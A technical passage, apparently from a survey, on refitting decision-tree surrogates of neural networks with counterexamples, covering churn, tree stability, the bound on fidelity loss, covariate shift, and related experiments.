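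The proof treats each refit as a move in a game, where the algorithm picks the policy that would have done best on all earlier rounds, a strategy called Follow-The-Leader. If the loss is bowl-shaped, one more round of data moves its minimum only slightly, so the policy chosen before a round does almost as well on that round as the one chosen after it.

This argument fails for decision trees, because a little more data can make a completely different tree the best one. Suppose there are only two trees to choose from, and each new round of data goes against whichever is ahead. Follow-The-Leader then picks the wrong tree every time, while keeping either tree throughout would have been wrong only about half the time. A greedy algorithm such as CART doesn't follow the leader, because it only approximates the best tree. The theorem also covers any other learner whose average loss approaches that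 of the best fixed policy, but greedy tree fitting isn't guaranteed to do this.

People use the loop with trees anyway. VIPER, the algorithm behind the Pong tree, is a variant of DAgger that applies its extra weights by resampling the data. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends it to teams of agents, with trees at most six questions deep. In the simpler version, one tree acts among the other agents' networks during data collection. In the fuller version, all the trees act together, so the data include situations that arise when every agent has a tree in place of its network. Both versions generally did better than trees fitted to the networks' own episodes. Those baseline trees had neither the later rounds nor the resampling, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the aggregation contributed.

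### Rebuilding with the configuration held fixed

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) uses refitting to test simulations that are slow to run. One simulated day of its satellite example takes about 84 minutes to compute. The paper's tool, ARIsTEO, fits a fast surrogate to the simulator and searches the surrogate for an input that violates a requirement, such as keeping the satellite within two degrees of its target orientation. It then runs that input on the real simulator. If the simulator also violates the requirement, ARIsTEO has found a real failure. Otherwise the failure was spurious, and ARIsTEO adds the run to the training data and refits the surrogate.

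The rebuild stays within the same surrogate class. It keeps the *configuration*, meaning the form of the equation and the number of past values it uses, and re-estimates only the coefficients. Menghi and colleagues considered changing the configuration too, but judged that this could be too disruptive without good knowledge of the system.

The first surrogate is fitted to a single simulated run of about 2.8 million time steps. Each spurious test adds another run of the same length, so after one refinement half the fitting data come from an input the search picked, and after nine refinements 90% would come from such inputs. On five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than a standard tool that tests the simulator directly, and took 31% less time. On an automotive model, ARIsTEO found violations in 85–100% of runs, against 4–13% for the standard tool, but it had no consistent advantage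 on two smart-home models. Menghi and colleagues chose configurations by how quickly they led to violations, and deliberately not by prediction accuracy, so their results don't show whether the rebuilt surrogates came closer to the simulator on ordinary inputs.

### What a refit can do that a patch cannot

Suppose the toy surrogate was fitted to a small sample and has its threshold at 0.47, while the network's is at 0.5. A search returns 0.475, 0.482 and 0.496, all of which the network labels 0. Patching adds an exception around each point and leaves the threshold at 0.47. Refitting moves the threshold to somewhere between 0.496 and the nearest input labelled 1, because the algorithm fits one boundary to all three counterexamples together. This corrects almost the whole stretch between 0.47 and 0.5, including inputs that no search returned.

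A refit can also merge rules. Refitting a tree with twenty counterexamples from the band added to its training data could replace twenty narrow patches with two splits, if the tree's settings allow a leaf that small.

### A minimum leaf size

Many tree algorithms require each leaf to contain a minimum number of fitting points, so that no prediction is based on only a few inputs. Suppose a tree is fitted to 1,000 evenly spaced typical inputs and can have several splits, but needs at least 50 points in each leaf. The band contains only 20 of the inputs, so it can't have its own leaf, even though the class would contain a perfect copy of the network without this minimum. Adding 30 counterexamples from the band brings the count to 50 and allows the exact split.

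Adding fewer counterexamples also has an effect. CART first splits off all inputs at or above 0.90, then splits off the smallest leaf it is allowed to create, which contains the band and some ordinary inputs just above it. That leaf predicts 0 once its 0 labels outnumber its 1 labels.

| Counterexamples added | Points in the leaf that starts at 0.90 | Leaf's answer | Typical inputs fixed / broken | Fidelity on the 1,000 typical inputs |
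|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 zeros, 30 ones | 1 | 0 / 0 | 98% |
| 6 | 26 zeros, 24 ones | 0 | 20 / 24 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 30 zeros, 20 ones | 0 | 20 / 20 | 98% |
| 20 | 40 zeros, 10 ones | 0 | 20 / 10 | 99% |
| 30 | 50 zeros | 0 | 20 / 0 | 100% |

Refitting with six to nine counterexamples corrects the surrogate across the whole band but still lowers its fidelity, because the new leaf also has to include ordinary inputs, and it gets more of those wrong than it fixes in the band.

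The algorithm would accept the leaf even if all thirty extra points were copies of x = 0.91. The minimum number of points per leaf is meant to ensure that enough independent evidence supports each prediction, but counterexamples can meet the minimum without adding such evidence. This does no harm here because the network outputs 0 throughout the band.

### Why unrelated parts of a tree change

A greedy tree algorithm picks its top question first, by comparing how well each candidate separates the answers. Suppose that, among 1,000 inputs, question A leaves 200 on the wrong side and question B leaves 204. The tree starts with A. Now add ten counterexamples that B places correctly and A doesn't. A's errors rise to 210, B's stay at 204, and the new tree starts with B. Every question below it then works on a different subset of the data, so the algorithm chooses all of them afresh. One per cent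 more data has replaced the whole tree. (CART scores questions by a measure of impurity rather than by errors, but the same thing can happen.)

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) follows the statistician Leo Breiman in attributing this instability to the many trees that have quite different structures but predict almost equally well. A slight change in the data can therefore change which tree predicts best. Adding counterexamples is more likely to do this than adding random inputs, because the current tree gets every counterexample wrong. Its questions therefore tend to score worse on the new data.

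Adding a single data point has less effect. In experiments with boosted trees (many small trees whose outputs add up), *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) finds that adding or deleting one point usually leaves the best split unchanged, and that when the ranking of splits does change, the change is usually small. The method therefore keeps an old split that has slipped down the ranking by no more than a set tolerance, and retrains the branch below only if the split has slipped further.

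*COMNETS* (2025), on radio networks, used a non-greedy algorithm called TAO to fit a tree on 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. The structure stayed the same, and only the weights inside the questions changed slightly. But TAO starts with a tree of a given shape and re-optimises its questions, so the constant shape is partly built in. Slightly different weights can also still change answers near a boundary.

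### Churn

*Churn* is the share of inputs whose answer changes between two versions of a surrogate. Suppose a refit of a two-class surrogate fixes 150 of 10,000 held-out typical inputs and breaks 110. Churn is 2.6%, because 260 answers change, but fidelity rises by only 0.4 points, a net gain of 40 inputs. Forty changes could have produced the same gain. The other 220 cancel out in the fidelity score but still affect anyone who relied on the old answers. With more than two classes, churn also includes inputs on which the two versions give different wrong answers.

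*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) shows that churn can vary widely for the same gain in accuracy. If one classifier is 90% accurate and its successor 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1%, when the successor only corrects errors, to 19%, when the two never err on the same input. High churn also makes it harder to tell whether the new version is better. Labelling about ten of the changed answers is enough when churn is 1%, but it takes almost 1,000 when churn is 19%.

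This is easier with surrogates than in their setting, where people often have to supply the labels, because the network can label any number of changed inputs. In the example, if fixes and breaks were equally likely, at least 150 of the 260 changes would be fixes less than 1% of the time. With 15 fixes and 11 breaks on 1,000 inputs, luck could easily explain the difference. Rereading the surrogate still takes a lot of work, though, and someone who had checked the old tree by hand may have to start again after a refit.

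Refitting causes churn even without counterexamples. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on nine chemistry datasets. Each network in a pair used its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the same training set. The two differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, yet disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules. These figures probably overstate the churn from a counterexample refit, because two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original data, while a refit keeps every old input. The experiment also didn't test trees. Still, it suggests a useful baseline, which is to refit the surrogate on resampled typical inputs without counterexamples and count how many answers change.

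### Keeping the refit close to the old surrogate

One group of remedies pulls the new model's answers towards the old one's. Cormier and colleagues code the two classes as −1 and +1 and replace each training label y with a softened label ỹ, where f_old(x) is the old model's output:

$$\tilde y = \begin{cases} \alpha f_{\text{old}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old model was right on } x \\ \varepsilon\, y & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

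They then fit a regression model to the new labels. With α and ε both at 0.5, this cut churn by 14% to 46% across three datasets and three learning algorithms, and the new version's accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.2 points. For random forests (averages of many trees), the cuts were 17%, 31% and 14%.

If the old surrogate answers only −1 or +1, α makes no difference, and inputs it got right keep their full labels. Counterexamples are inputs it got wrong, so each counts for only ε of a point when a leaf decides its answer. In the leaf-size example with ε = 0.5, the 20 typical inputs in the band also count half. The leaf then needs 14 counterexamples, not six, before it answers 0, and by then it fixes 20 typical inputs and breaks 16. This removes the stretch in which the refit lowered fidelity, but it delays the correction.

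Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, mix the labels instead, giving weight λ to the true label and 1 − λ to the old model's predicted probabilities. They prove that this yields approximately the same model as minimising the loss under an explicit limit on churn. In their experiments with neural networks it also clearly beat the softened labels of Cormier and colleagues, which don't take into account how confident the old model was when it was wrong. If the surrogate outputs only class labels, there is no confidence to use, and with two classes the methods coincide, giving a counterexample 2λ − 1 times the weight of an ordinary point. At λ = 0.5 the counterexample has no effect, and below that the refit learns the old mistake again. The proof for the fitted model also assumes that the average of any two models in the class is itself in the class.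 Trees of limited depth don't have this property, because averaging two of them usually gives a deeper tree.

Other remedies act on the tree's structure. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, want to spare the person who has to approve each new version. Their algorithm, Keep-Regrow, minimises

$$L = \text{errors} + \alpha \cdot (\text{nodes in the new tree}) + \beta \cdot (\text{nodes not in the old tree})$$

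Starting at the top of the tree, the method decides at each node whether to keep the question and continue below it or discard the whole branch and grow a new one. With the suggested settings, α = 5 and β = 1, isolating the toy band means replacing one leaf with five new nodes. That adds four nodes to the tree and counts as five changes, for a total penalty of 25 errors. The band's 20 typical inputs aren't enough to offset this penalty, but with six counterexamples they are (leaving aside any minimum leaf size). In tests on six large datasets, the trees were more similar to their predecessors than retrained trees were, and accuracy fell by only a fraction of a percentage point. Setting β to zero, which keeps an old branch whenever a new one would be no better on the fitting data, usually increased similarity without reducing accuracy. The printed recursive formula adds the penalty to nodes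 that stay the same, so implementations should follow the description in the text instead.

Bertsimas and Digalakis choose among many candidate trees by measuring how much their structures differ. They describe each tree as a set of paths, each with a range for every feature and an answer, and match the paths of one tree to those of the other. Moving the toy threshold from 0.5 to 0.47 changes one end of one range by 0.03 on each path, which gives a distance of 0.015 per path. A changed answer would add 2 with their suggested weighting. Across six medical datasets, their method improved stability by 38% on average and lowered predictive power by 4.6%, a much larger loss than Keep-Regrow's, although the two measure stability differently.

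Keeping a refitted tree's structure similar is a separate goal from keeping its predictions similar. Two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and agree on every input, while a small shift in a threshold near the root can change many predictions if many inputs lie close to it. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) aims for similar predictions. These matter most to people who act on the surrogate's output, while someone who has to read and approve the tree benefits more from a stable structure.

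Hoeffding trees avoid the refit by updating in place as data arrive, adding a split only once a statistical bound shows it to be reliably the best. But *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) cites recent work in which retraining ordinary trees did better wherever the data could be stored, and the n typical inputs behind a surrogate are usually easy to store. Simmons and colleagues found the same with a faster relative of the Hoeffding tree, which was less accurate after 10,000 points than their own tree was after 1,000. On some batches it also replaced its top question and lost most of its similarity to the previous version.

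Prastalo and Jablonka found that bagging, which averages several models trained on different bootstrap samples, cut churn by 40% to 54% without loss of accuracy. But nobody can trace an average of five trees by hand, so bagging defeats the purpose of a surrogate. They also ranked test molecules by how much a single retraining changed the prediction, and the top 30% contained between 58% and 100% of the answers that flipped. An auditor with little time could rank a surrogate's answers the same way and check the least stable ones first, which takes only one extra fit and doesn't change the surrogate.

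## Why do accumulated counterexamples pull the fit away from typical inputs?

A refit gives each typical input and each counterexample equal weight, so the group with more examples has more influence on the fit. Typical inputs appear in the fitting data about as often as they do in use, but the number of counterexamples depends on how long someone searches for them. As counterexamples accumulate, the fitting data become less like the inputs the network receives in use, and the surrogate that best fits the data can be a poor copy of the network on typical inputs.

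### The fitting data as a mixture

Let e_T(g) be the share of the n typical inputs on which surrogate g disagrees with the network, and e_C(g) the share of the k counterexamples on which it does. The refit minimises the total number of disagreements, n·e_T(g) + k·e_C(g). Dividing by n + k doesn't change which surrogate wins, and it gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,e_T(g) + \lambda\,e_C(g), \qquad \lambda = \frac{k}{n+k}$$

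Here λ is the *counterexample share*, the fraction of the fitting data that came from the search. With 1,000 typical inputs and 250 counterexamples, λ is 20%. The refit then weights the counterexamples as if they were a fifth of the inputs the surrogate will be used on, even if only one typical input in a million falls among them.

### How much an exact refit can lose

Suppose the algorithm really does find the minimum. Let g\* be the surrogate in the class with the lowest error on the typical inputs, and ĝ the refit. Since ĝ minimises the mixed error, g\* can't do better on it:

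$$(1-\lambda)\,e_T(\hat g) + \lambda\,e_C(\hat g) \;\le\; (1-\lambda)\,e_T(g^*) + \lambda\,e_C(g^*)$$

Moving the typical errors to one side gives

$$e_T(\hat g) - e_T(g^*) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[e_C(g^*) - e_C(\hat g)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{k}{n}$$

The last step holds because the bracket is a difference between two shares and can't exceed 1. So the error on typical inputs is at most k/n above the lowest error the class can achieve. Adding 50 counterexamples to 1,000 typical inputs raises that error by at most 5 percentage points. To keep the worst-case increase below one point, a refit needs more than 100 typical inputs per counterexample. Once k reaches n, the bound no longer limits the error.

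The middle expression is tighter and easy to compute after a refit. It means an exact refit never loses more typical inputs than it gains counterexamples. If the old surrogate was g\* and the refit corrects only 12 of the 50 counterexamples, it has lost at most 12 typical inputs, or 1.2 points.

All this concerns the n typical inputs in the fitting data, so the comparison on held-out inputs is still necessary.

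### The jump in the running example

We can return to the one-threshold surrogate with 1,000 evenly spaced typical inputs and add k counterexamples. Twenty of the typical inputs lie in the band from 0.90 to 0.92, where the network outputs 0, and all k counterexamples come from that band.

Only the thresholds 0.5 and 0.92 matter, because any other threshold does worse than one of them. At 0.5, the surrogate is wrong on the 20 typical inputs in the band and on all k counterexamples, which makes 20 + k errors. At 0.92, it is right on the whole band but wrong on every input from 0.50 to 0.90, which makes 400 errors regardless of k.

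| Counterexamples k | Share λ | Errors with threshold 0.5 | Errors with threshold 0.92 | Fidelity of the refit on typical inputs | Largest loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20 | 400 | 98% | 0 points |
| 100 | 9.1% | 120 | 400 | 98% | 10 points |
| 380 | 27.5% | 400 | 400 | tie: 98% or 60% | 38 points |
| 381 | 27.6% | 401 | 400 | 60% | 38.1 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,020 | 400 | 60% | 100 points |

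The threshold stays at 0.5 for the first 379 counterexamples, and the surrogate gets all of them wrong. With 381, the threshold jumps to 0.92 and fidelity falls from 98% to 60%. The k/n bound allows a loss of 38.1 points, and the actual loss is 38, so no general argument could improve on the bound by much.

Someone who tracks only agreement on the counterexamples would see it rise from 0% to 100% at the same moment, and might conclude that the refit had finally worked.

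The ratio λ/(1 − λ) also appears in a classic result about corrupted data. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a learner that has a probability β on each draw of receiving a point chosen by an adversary instead of a genuine example. They proved that for almost any class of functions, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless β is below ε/(1 + ε), so the error can reach β/(1 − β). Their proof uses two candidate answers that differ only on rare points of total probability ε. The adversary supplies these rare points with the labels that the other candidate would give them. When β = (1 − β)ε, the two streams of data are identical and the learner has to guess.

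*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this with labels flipped at random, where many efficient algorithms can still reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any noise rate below one half. Random mistakes are scattered and mostly cancel out, but an adversary can put all the mistakes where they do the most harm. Counterexamples found by a search are concentrated in the same way.

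The analogy ends there because counterexamples are labeled with the network's real answers. The learner in Kearns and Li's proof fails because it can't tell good points from bad ones. Whoever runs a refit knows which points came from the search, and the toy surrogate fails only because one threshold can't fit both groups.

### Greedy fits can lose more

The k/n bound holds only for an exact minimiser. Kearns and Li point out that finding the candidate with the fewest disagreements may take an exhaustive search, which ordinary tree algorithms don't attempt. A few counterexamples can change a greedy tree's first split, and the resulting tree may be one that an exact solver would never return.

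For example, suppose a tree can test two features on each input, and that on all 1,000 typical inputs the network answers 1 exactly when two yes-or-no features, a and b, differ. A tree that tests a and then b copies the network perfectly, but neither feature predicts the answer well on its own. Testing only a leaves 470 errors, testing only b leaves 500, and testing only an irrelevant feature c leaves 475 by chance. The greedy algorithm starts with a because it leaves the fewest errors, then tests b and gets every input right.

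Now a search finds ten rare inputs on which the network departs from this pattern. Suppose a question about a gets all ten wrong and one about c gets all ten right. Asking about a first then leaves 480 errors and asking about c still leaves 475, so the algorithm starts with c. It has only one question left, so it can't check both a and b. The new tree is wrong on about 47% of typical inputs, although k/n is only 1%. An exact solver would have returned a tree with at most ten errors, since the old tree makes no more than that.

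This example is deliberately unfavorable to a greedy tree. In practice, a greedy tree is usually deep enough to recover from a poor first split, but recovery is not guaranteed.

### When the class contains the network

Refitting often doesn't reduce accuracy on typical inputs. If the surrogate class contains an exact copy of the network, that copy makes no errors on typical inputs or counterexamples. Its weighted error is therefore zero at every value of λ, which makes it a best fit. In the running example, a surrogate with a threshold and one exception interval can copy the toy network exactly, so adding any number of counterexamples from the band would not make the fit worse on typical inputs.

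A surrogate doesn't always have to copy the network exactly to fit counterexamples without losing fidelity elsewhere. In the toy example, the refit that moved the threshold from 0.47 towards 0.5 raised agreement on both groups. Counterexamples reduce fidelity only when fitting them forces errors on other inputs.

For small networks, it is possible to build a class that is large enough. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, prove that a network whose neurons are ReLUs (each outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) and which answers with its highest-scoring option has an exactly equivalent tree. Their algorithm works down from the root:

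1. If some neuron can be either on or off for the inputs reaching a node, split there on whether it is on.
2. Once every neuron is settled, the output scores are linear in the input. If more than one option can still have the highest score, split on which of two scores is higher.
3. Otherwise only one answer is possible, so make the node a leaf.

Before each split, a linear program checks that inputs can reach both sides, which prunes branches that no input could use. The smallest example network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and three possible answers, and becomes a tree with three leaves.

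Chang and colleagues tested the method on controllers for two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Every conversion took under a minute. For the car, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network, and for the pole it was up to twice as fast.

These trees are exact but hard to read, because each question compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, while a question in an ordinary tree tests a single feature. The size of the tree grows polynomially with the width of the network, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the method suits networks with very few inputs. A tree with only fifteen questions normally can't match the network exactly.

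### When the class is too small

Statisticians call a model class *misspecified* when it doesn't contain the function that produces the answers. *Covariate shift* occurs when the distribution of inputs differs between fitting and use but the right answer for each input stays the same. Refitting on counterexamples deliberately creates covariate shift, because it changes the distribution of inputs used for fitting but not the network's answer to any input.

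Whether the shift matters depends on whether the model class is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the truth. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) compares ways of weighting the observations when fitting a probability model. As the sample grows, equal weights are optimal if the class contains the truth, even though the inputs come from the wrong distribution. If it doesn't, the optimal weight is the ratio of an input's density in use to its density in the data. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two. A misspecified class has to get something wrong, and the distribution of the fitting data determines which errors add least to the fitting loss. In the toy example, the class must be wrong either on the band or on the stretch from 0.50 to 0.90, and λ determines which.

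*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) strengthens the positive half of the result by showing that when the model class contains the true distribution, no method has a better worst case than the ordinary unweighted fit. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that modern models are often large enough to represent almost any true distribution. A surrogate is deliberately small, so its user can't rely on the same argument.

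Least squares can choose a model that does badly on the inputs in use even when the class contains a good approximation. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) assume that one model in a class of models with numerical outputs is within ε of the truth on every input. They construct a second model that is perfect almost everywhere but badly wrong in one small region. The two have nearly the same average squared error on the fitting data, so ordinary least squares can pick the second, and if inputs in use fall mostly in the small region, its error on them is far larger than ε². In the worst case that error is about Cε², even with unlimited data, where C is the largest ratio between an input's density in use and its density in the fitting data. They remove the factor C with an alternative fit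 that compares candidates in pairs, using only inputs where the two differ by more than a set margin.

For a refit, C is small. The fitting data still contain the typical distribution at weight 1 − λ, so the ratio is at most 1/(1 − λ) = 1 + k/n. With 381 counterexamples and 1,000 typical inputs, that is 1.38. If some numerical surrogate stays within 0.1 of the network everywhere, its squared error on typical inputs is at most 0.01, and a refit on unlimited data with the same share of counterexamples has a squared error of at most 0.0138 there. So surrogates that can stay close to the network everywhere lose little accuracy on typical inputs until k is comparable to n.

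The toy threshold lacks this protection because its answers are 0 or 1, so whenever it is wrong, it is wrong by the full amount. Decision trees that output classes lack it for the same reason.

### Correctly labelled points can hurt even a class that is large enough

With limited data, extra points can also make the fit worse even when the model class contains the true function. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied why training image classifiers on adversarially altered images often makes them less accurate on ordinary ones. Earlier explanations assumed that no classifier could do well on both, or that the model class was too weak to contain one that could. Raghunathan and colleagues removed both assumptions and still found a loss of accuracy, using linear models and noiseless labels.

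The fit moves away from typical inputs because many models fit a small dataset perfectly, and the algorithm chooses among them by a built-in preference. In their analysis, it prefers the smallest weights. Suppose a model multiplies three features by three weights and adds the results, and the true weights on the first two features are 1 and 0. If the only training point is (0, 0, 1), it determines the third weight but doesn't constrain the other two, so the algorithm sets both to zero.

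Adding the point (1, 1, 0), correctly labelled 1, means the first two weights have to add up to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is ½ and ½. The first weight's error falls from 1 to ½, but the second weight, which was exactly right, is now off by ½.

How much each mistake matters depends on the typical inputs. If the first two features are uncorrelated and have average squared sizes s₁ and s₂, the expected squared error is s₁ before the extra point is added and (s₁ + s₂)/4 after. The extra point increases the error whenever s₂ is more than three times s₁. With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the extra point's label is correct and the model class contains the true model.

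Raghunathan and colleagues also derive conditions under which extra points can't raise the error on typical inputs. One is that all features are uncorrelated and equally large, so that the preference for small weights matches what matters on typical inputs. Another is that the combined data determine every weight, so the preference has no effect. A single extra point is also safe if it lies along one of the natural axes of variation of the typical inputs (an eigenvector of their covariance matrix).

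The general case can be pictured as fitting a smooth curve to points from a staircase. With a few points, the curve is nearly a straight line and fits the staircase well overall. Adding correct points right next to the existing ones forces the curve to be flat at each step, and to stay smooth it then bends far from the staircase where data are sparse. The curve captures more local detail but follows the overall trend less well.

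They prove that a method called robust self-training avoids this loss of accuracy for linear models. The method fits the extra points but otherwise keeps the new model's predictions as close as possible to the old model's on a large supply of typical inputs. It uses the old model to label those inputs because true labels are scarce. For a surrogate, the network itself can label as many typical inputs as needed.

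The theory applies most directly to surrogates with more adjustable weights than data points, such as a linear surrogate over many features. A shallow tree fitted to thousands of inputs rarely has several perfect fits. A milder form of the effect still occurs in such a tree, because the fitting algorithm also determines the position of a threshold between two data points, and counterexamples from one side can shift that position.

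This kind of loss shrinks with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew. A loss caused by too small a class persists, so anyone refitting a surrogate can tell which problem they have by doubling n and k together, which keeps λ the same. If the loss on typical inputs shrinks, there were too few data. If it persists, the class can't fit both groups. The toy example would give this second result, because its jump to 0.92 comes at the same share for any n.

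### Why the share keeps growing

A refinement loop normally keeps its n typical inputs fixed and adds new counterexamples in each round. If each round adds m counterexamples, they make up rm/(n + rm) of the data after r rounds. With n = 1,000 and m = 50, this share passes a quarter in the seventh round and reaches a half in the twentieth. The toy surrogate would jump to 0.92 in the eighth round, when k reaches 400.

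Each search returns only inputs where the current surrogate disagrees with the network. If the surrogate class can fit those inputs without creating errors elsewhere, the disagreement goes away after a refit or two, and the search stops returning inputs from that region. Otherwise the disagreement remains, and the next search finds it again. Over many rounds, the dataset fills up with the cases the surrogate is least able to fit.

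Counterexamples pull the fit away just as quickly when they come from a region that is rare in use. If the toy band ran only from 0.90 to 0.90002, one in 50,000 typical inputs would land in it, and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A solver could still return any number of inputs from it. After 401 of them, the best threshold would jump from 0.5 to 0.90002 and fidelity would drop from 99.998% to 60%. A patch on the same region could raise fidelity by at most 0.002 percentage points, without lowering it elsewhere.

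Random sampling doesn't have this problem if the loop keeps every input it draws. Finding 381 counterexamples in the original band by sampling typical inputs would take about 19,050 draws. If all of those draws were added to the data, including the ones on which the models agreed, counterexamples would make up 2% of the new inputs, the same share as in use. A threshold of 0.5 would then give about 400 errors on roughly 20,000 inputs, and a threshold of 0.92 about 8,000. The refit shifts only when the loop discards the agreements, and DAgger keeps them.

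A loop that runs past the jump can also swing back and forth. At k = 381 the toy threshold is at 0.92, so the surrogate is wrong on every input between 0.50 and 0.90. The next search returns inputs from that range, and two of them are enough to make 0.5 the better threshold again, by 401 errors to 402. The search then returns to the band, and two more inputs from it move the threshold back to 0.92. Fidelity alternates between 98% and 60%, and the result depends on when the loop stops, unless someone keeps the version that does best on held-out typical inputs.

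Datasets built by collecting a model's failures can drift in the same way. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) analyses a benchmark that alternates between fitting a model and collecting new examples that the model gets wrong. It finds no provable benefit from continuing beyond three rounds. When no model in the class can fit every label, the collected data concentrate on mislabelled examples and stop representing the underlying distribution. A surrogate's counterexamples are correctly labelled, but if its model class can't express them, the surrogate will keep getting them wrong, as it would mislabelled examples.

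New failures become rarer when the model can learn from earlier ones. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), crowd workers wrote 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds, trying to fool a model. They fooled it about equally often in every round when it stayed the same, but less often over time when the researchers updated it between rounds. A falling rate of new counterexamples is a good sign for a refinement loop, while a constant rate from the same region suggests that the surrogate class can't represent what the network does there.

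## How much accuracy on typical inputs has retraining on counterexamples cost in experiments?

*Drawdown* is the accuracy or fidelity on typical inputs that a surrogate loses through a correction. In the toy example, retraining on 381 counterexamples caused a drawdown of 38 points, but real models and data may behave quite differently.

No published study appears to have measured how much fidelity a tree or rule list loses on typical inputs when it is refit on counterexamples from the network it imitates. The measurement would be simple. One would fit a tree to a network, find counterexamples, refit, and compare fidelity on held-out typical inputs before and after. The experiments on small models each lack some part of this. The fuller comparisons come from large neural networks trained on true labels instead of another model's answers. They measure accuracy, not fidelity, so they are only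 indirect evidence about surrogates.

### The nearest results on small models

The closest evidence comes from the warehouse robot's tree. Ceder and colleagues saved it after every 25 practice layouts and ran each saved version, without the language model, on the same 20 held-out layouts. Every version from all three runs handled between 16 and 19 of them correctly, so the corrections never caused a large drop in performance on these layouts. But the corrections were local patches rather than retraining, and the score measures the robot's successes, not the tree's agreement with the language model. Each layout also counts for five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a drop of two or three points.

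In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) did retrain trees on counterexamples, but the trees had learned by trial and error rather than by imitating a network. The trees balance a pole on a cart or drive an underpowered car up a hill. A verifier computes which states a tree can reach and returns the regions that lead to a failure. Fine-tuning then starts half of the practice episodes in those regions and half in ordinary starting positions. On the pole task, the number of steps the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 on average. Two rounds of verification and fine-tuning with counterexamples got as far as ten rounds without them. On the car task, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps.

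Those gains are in the worst case, which can be almost unrelated to a tree's average performance. Among the pole-balancing trees with near-maximal average scores, none was provably safe for the full 200 steps, and one was provably safe for only 27. So the extra verified steps don't show whether the average score on ordinary starts rose or fell.

Work on copying a model through its public interface does use surrogates, though neural ones. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) considers a lender whose system tells each rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. Someone copying the system can train a surrogate on these "approved" points, which all lie just on the approval side of the lender's boundary. Training tends to leave a margin between a boundary and the nearest data, so the surrogate's boundary shifts towards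 the rejected side, where there are no equally close points to push it back.

These points aren't counterexamples, because the surrogate may already match the target on them. But training on them still moves the surrogate's boundary away from the right place, even when the surrogate is flexible and the labels come from the target. Dissanayake and Dutta got higher fidelity on four real datasets with a loss that treats the points as lying near the boundary. They compared two ways of using the points, so their result doesn't show how much accuracy drops when the points are added.

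### An object detector that lost nothing

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, 2018) retrained squeezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in road scenes. A program made all the images by pasting cars onto road backgrounds, so it could label them automatically. The original training and test sets had 1,500 and 750 images. An image counted as a counterexample if the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) or recall (the share of real cars it found) was below 0.75.

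In each round, Dreossi and colleagues put half of the new counterexamples in a training pool and kept the rest for testing. They retrained the detector with counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set, kept the best of the four detectors, and searched for its failures in the next round. The table gives the range of precision across the four amounts, except for the two entries marked with an asterisk, which give the precision of the detector used in the next round.

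| Detector | Original test set | Round 1 counterexamples | Round 2 counterexamples | Round 3 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.985 | 0.70 | | |
| After round 1 | 0.984–0.988 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.59* | |
| After round 2 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.73–0.86 | 0.72–0.82 | 0.53* |
| After round 3 | 0.983–0.997 | 0.71–0.84 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.76–0.88 |

Precision on the original test set never fell more than 0.2 points below its starting value, and recall rose in every case. If each round's counterexamples stay in the training set, as in the paper's formula, then by the third round they numbered between 75% and 117% of the original images, or 43% to 54% of the whole set. At that share, the k/n bound gives almost no protection against a loss of accuracy.

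The absence of loss fits the mixture argument, since the detector evidently had room to learn the new images without getting worse on the old ones. The counterexamples were also ordinary images that the detector happened to get wrong, because they came from uniform random sampling with the same image program. They became harder to find, as expected if retraining was fixing the failures. The search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and Dreossi and colleagues gave up on a fourth after more than 50.

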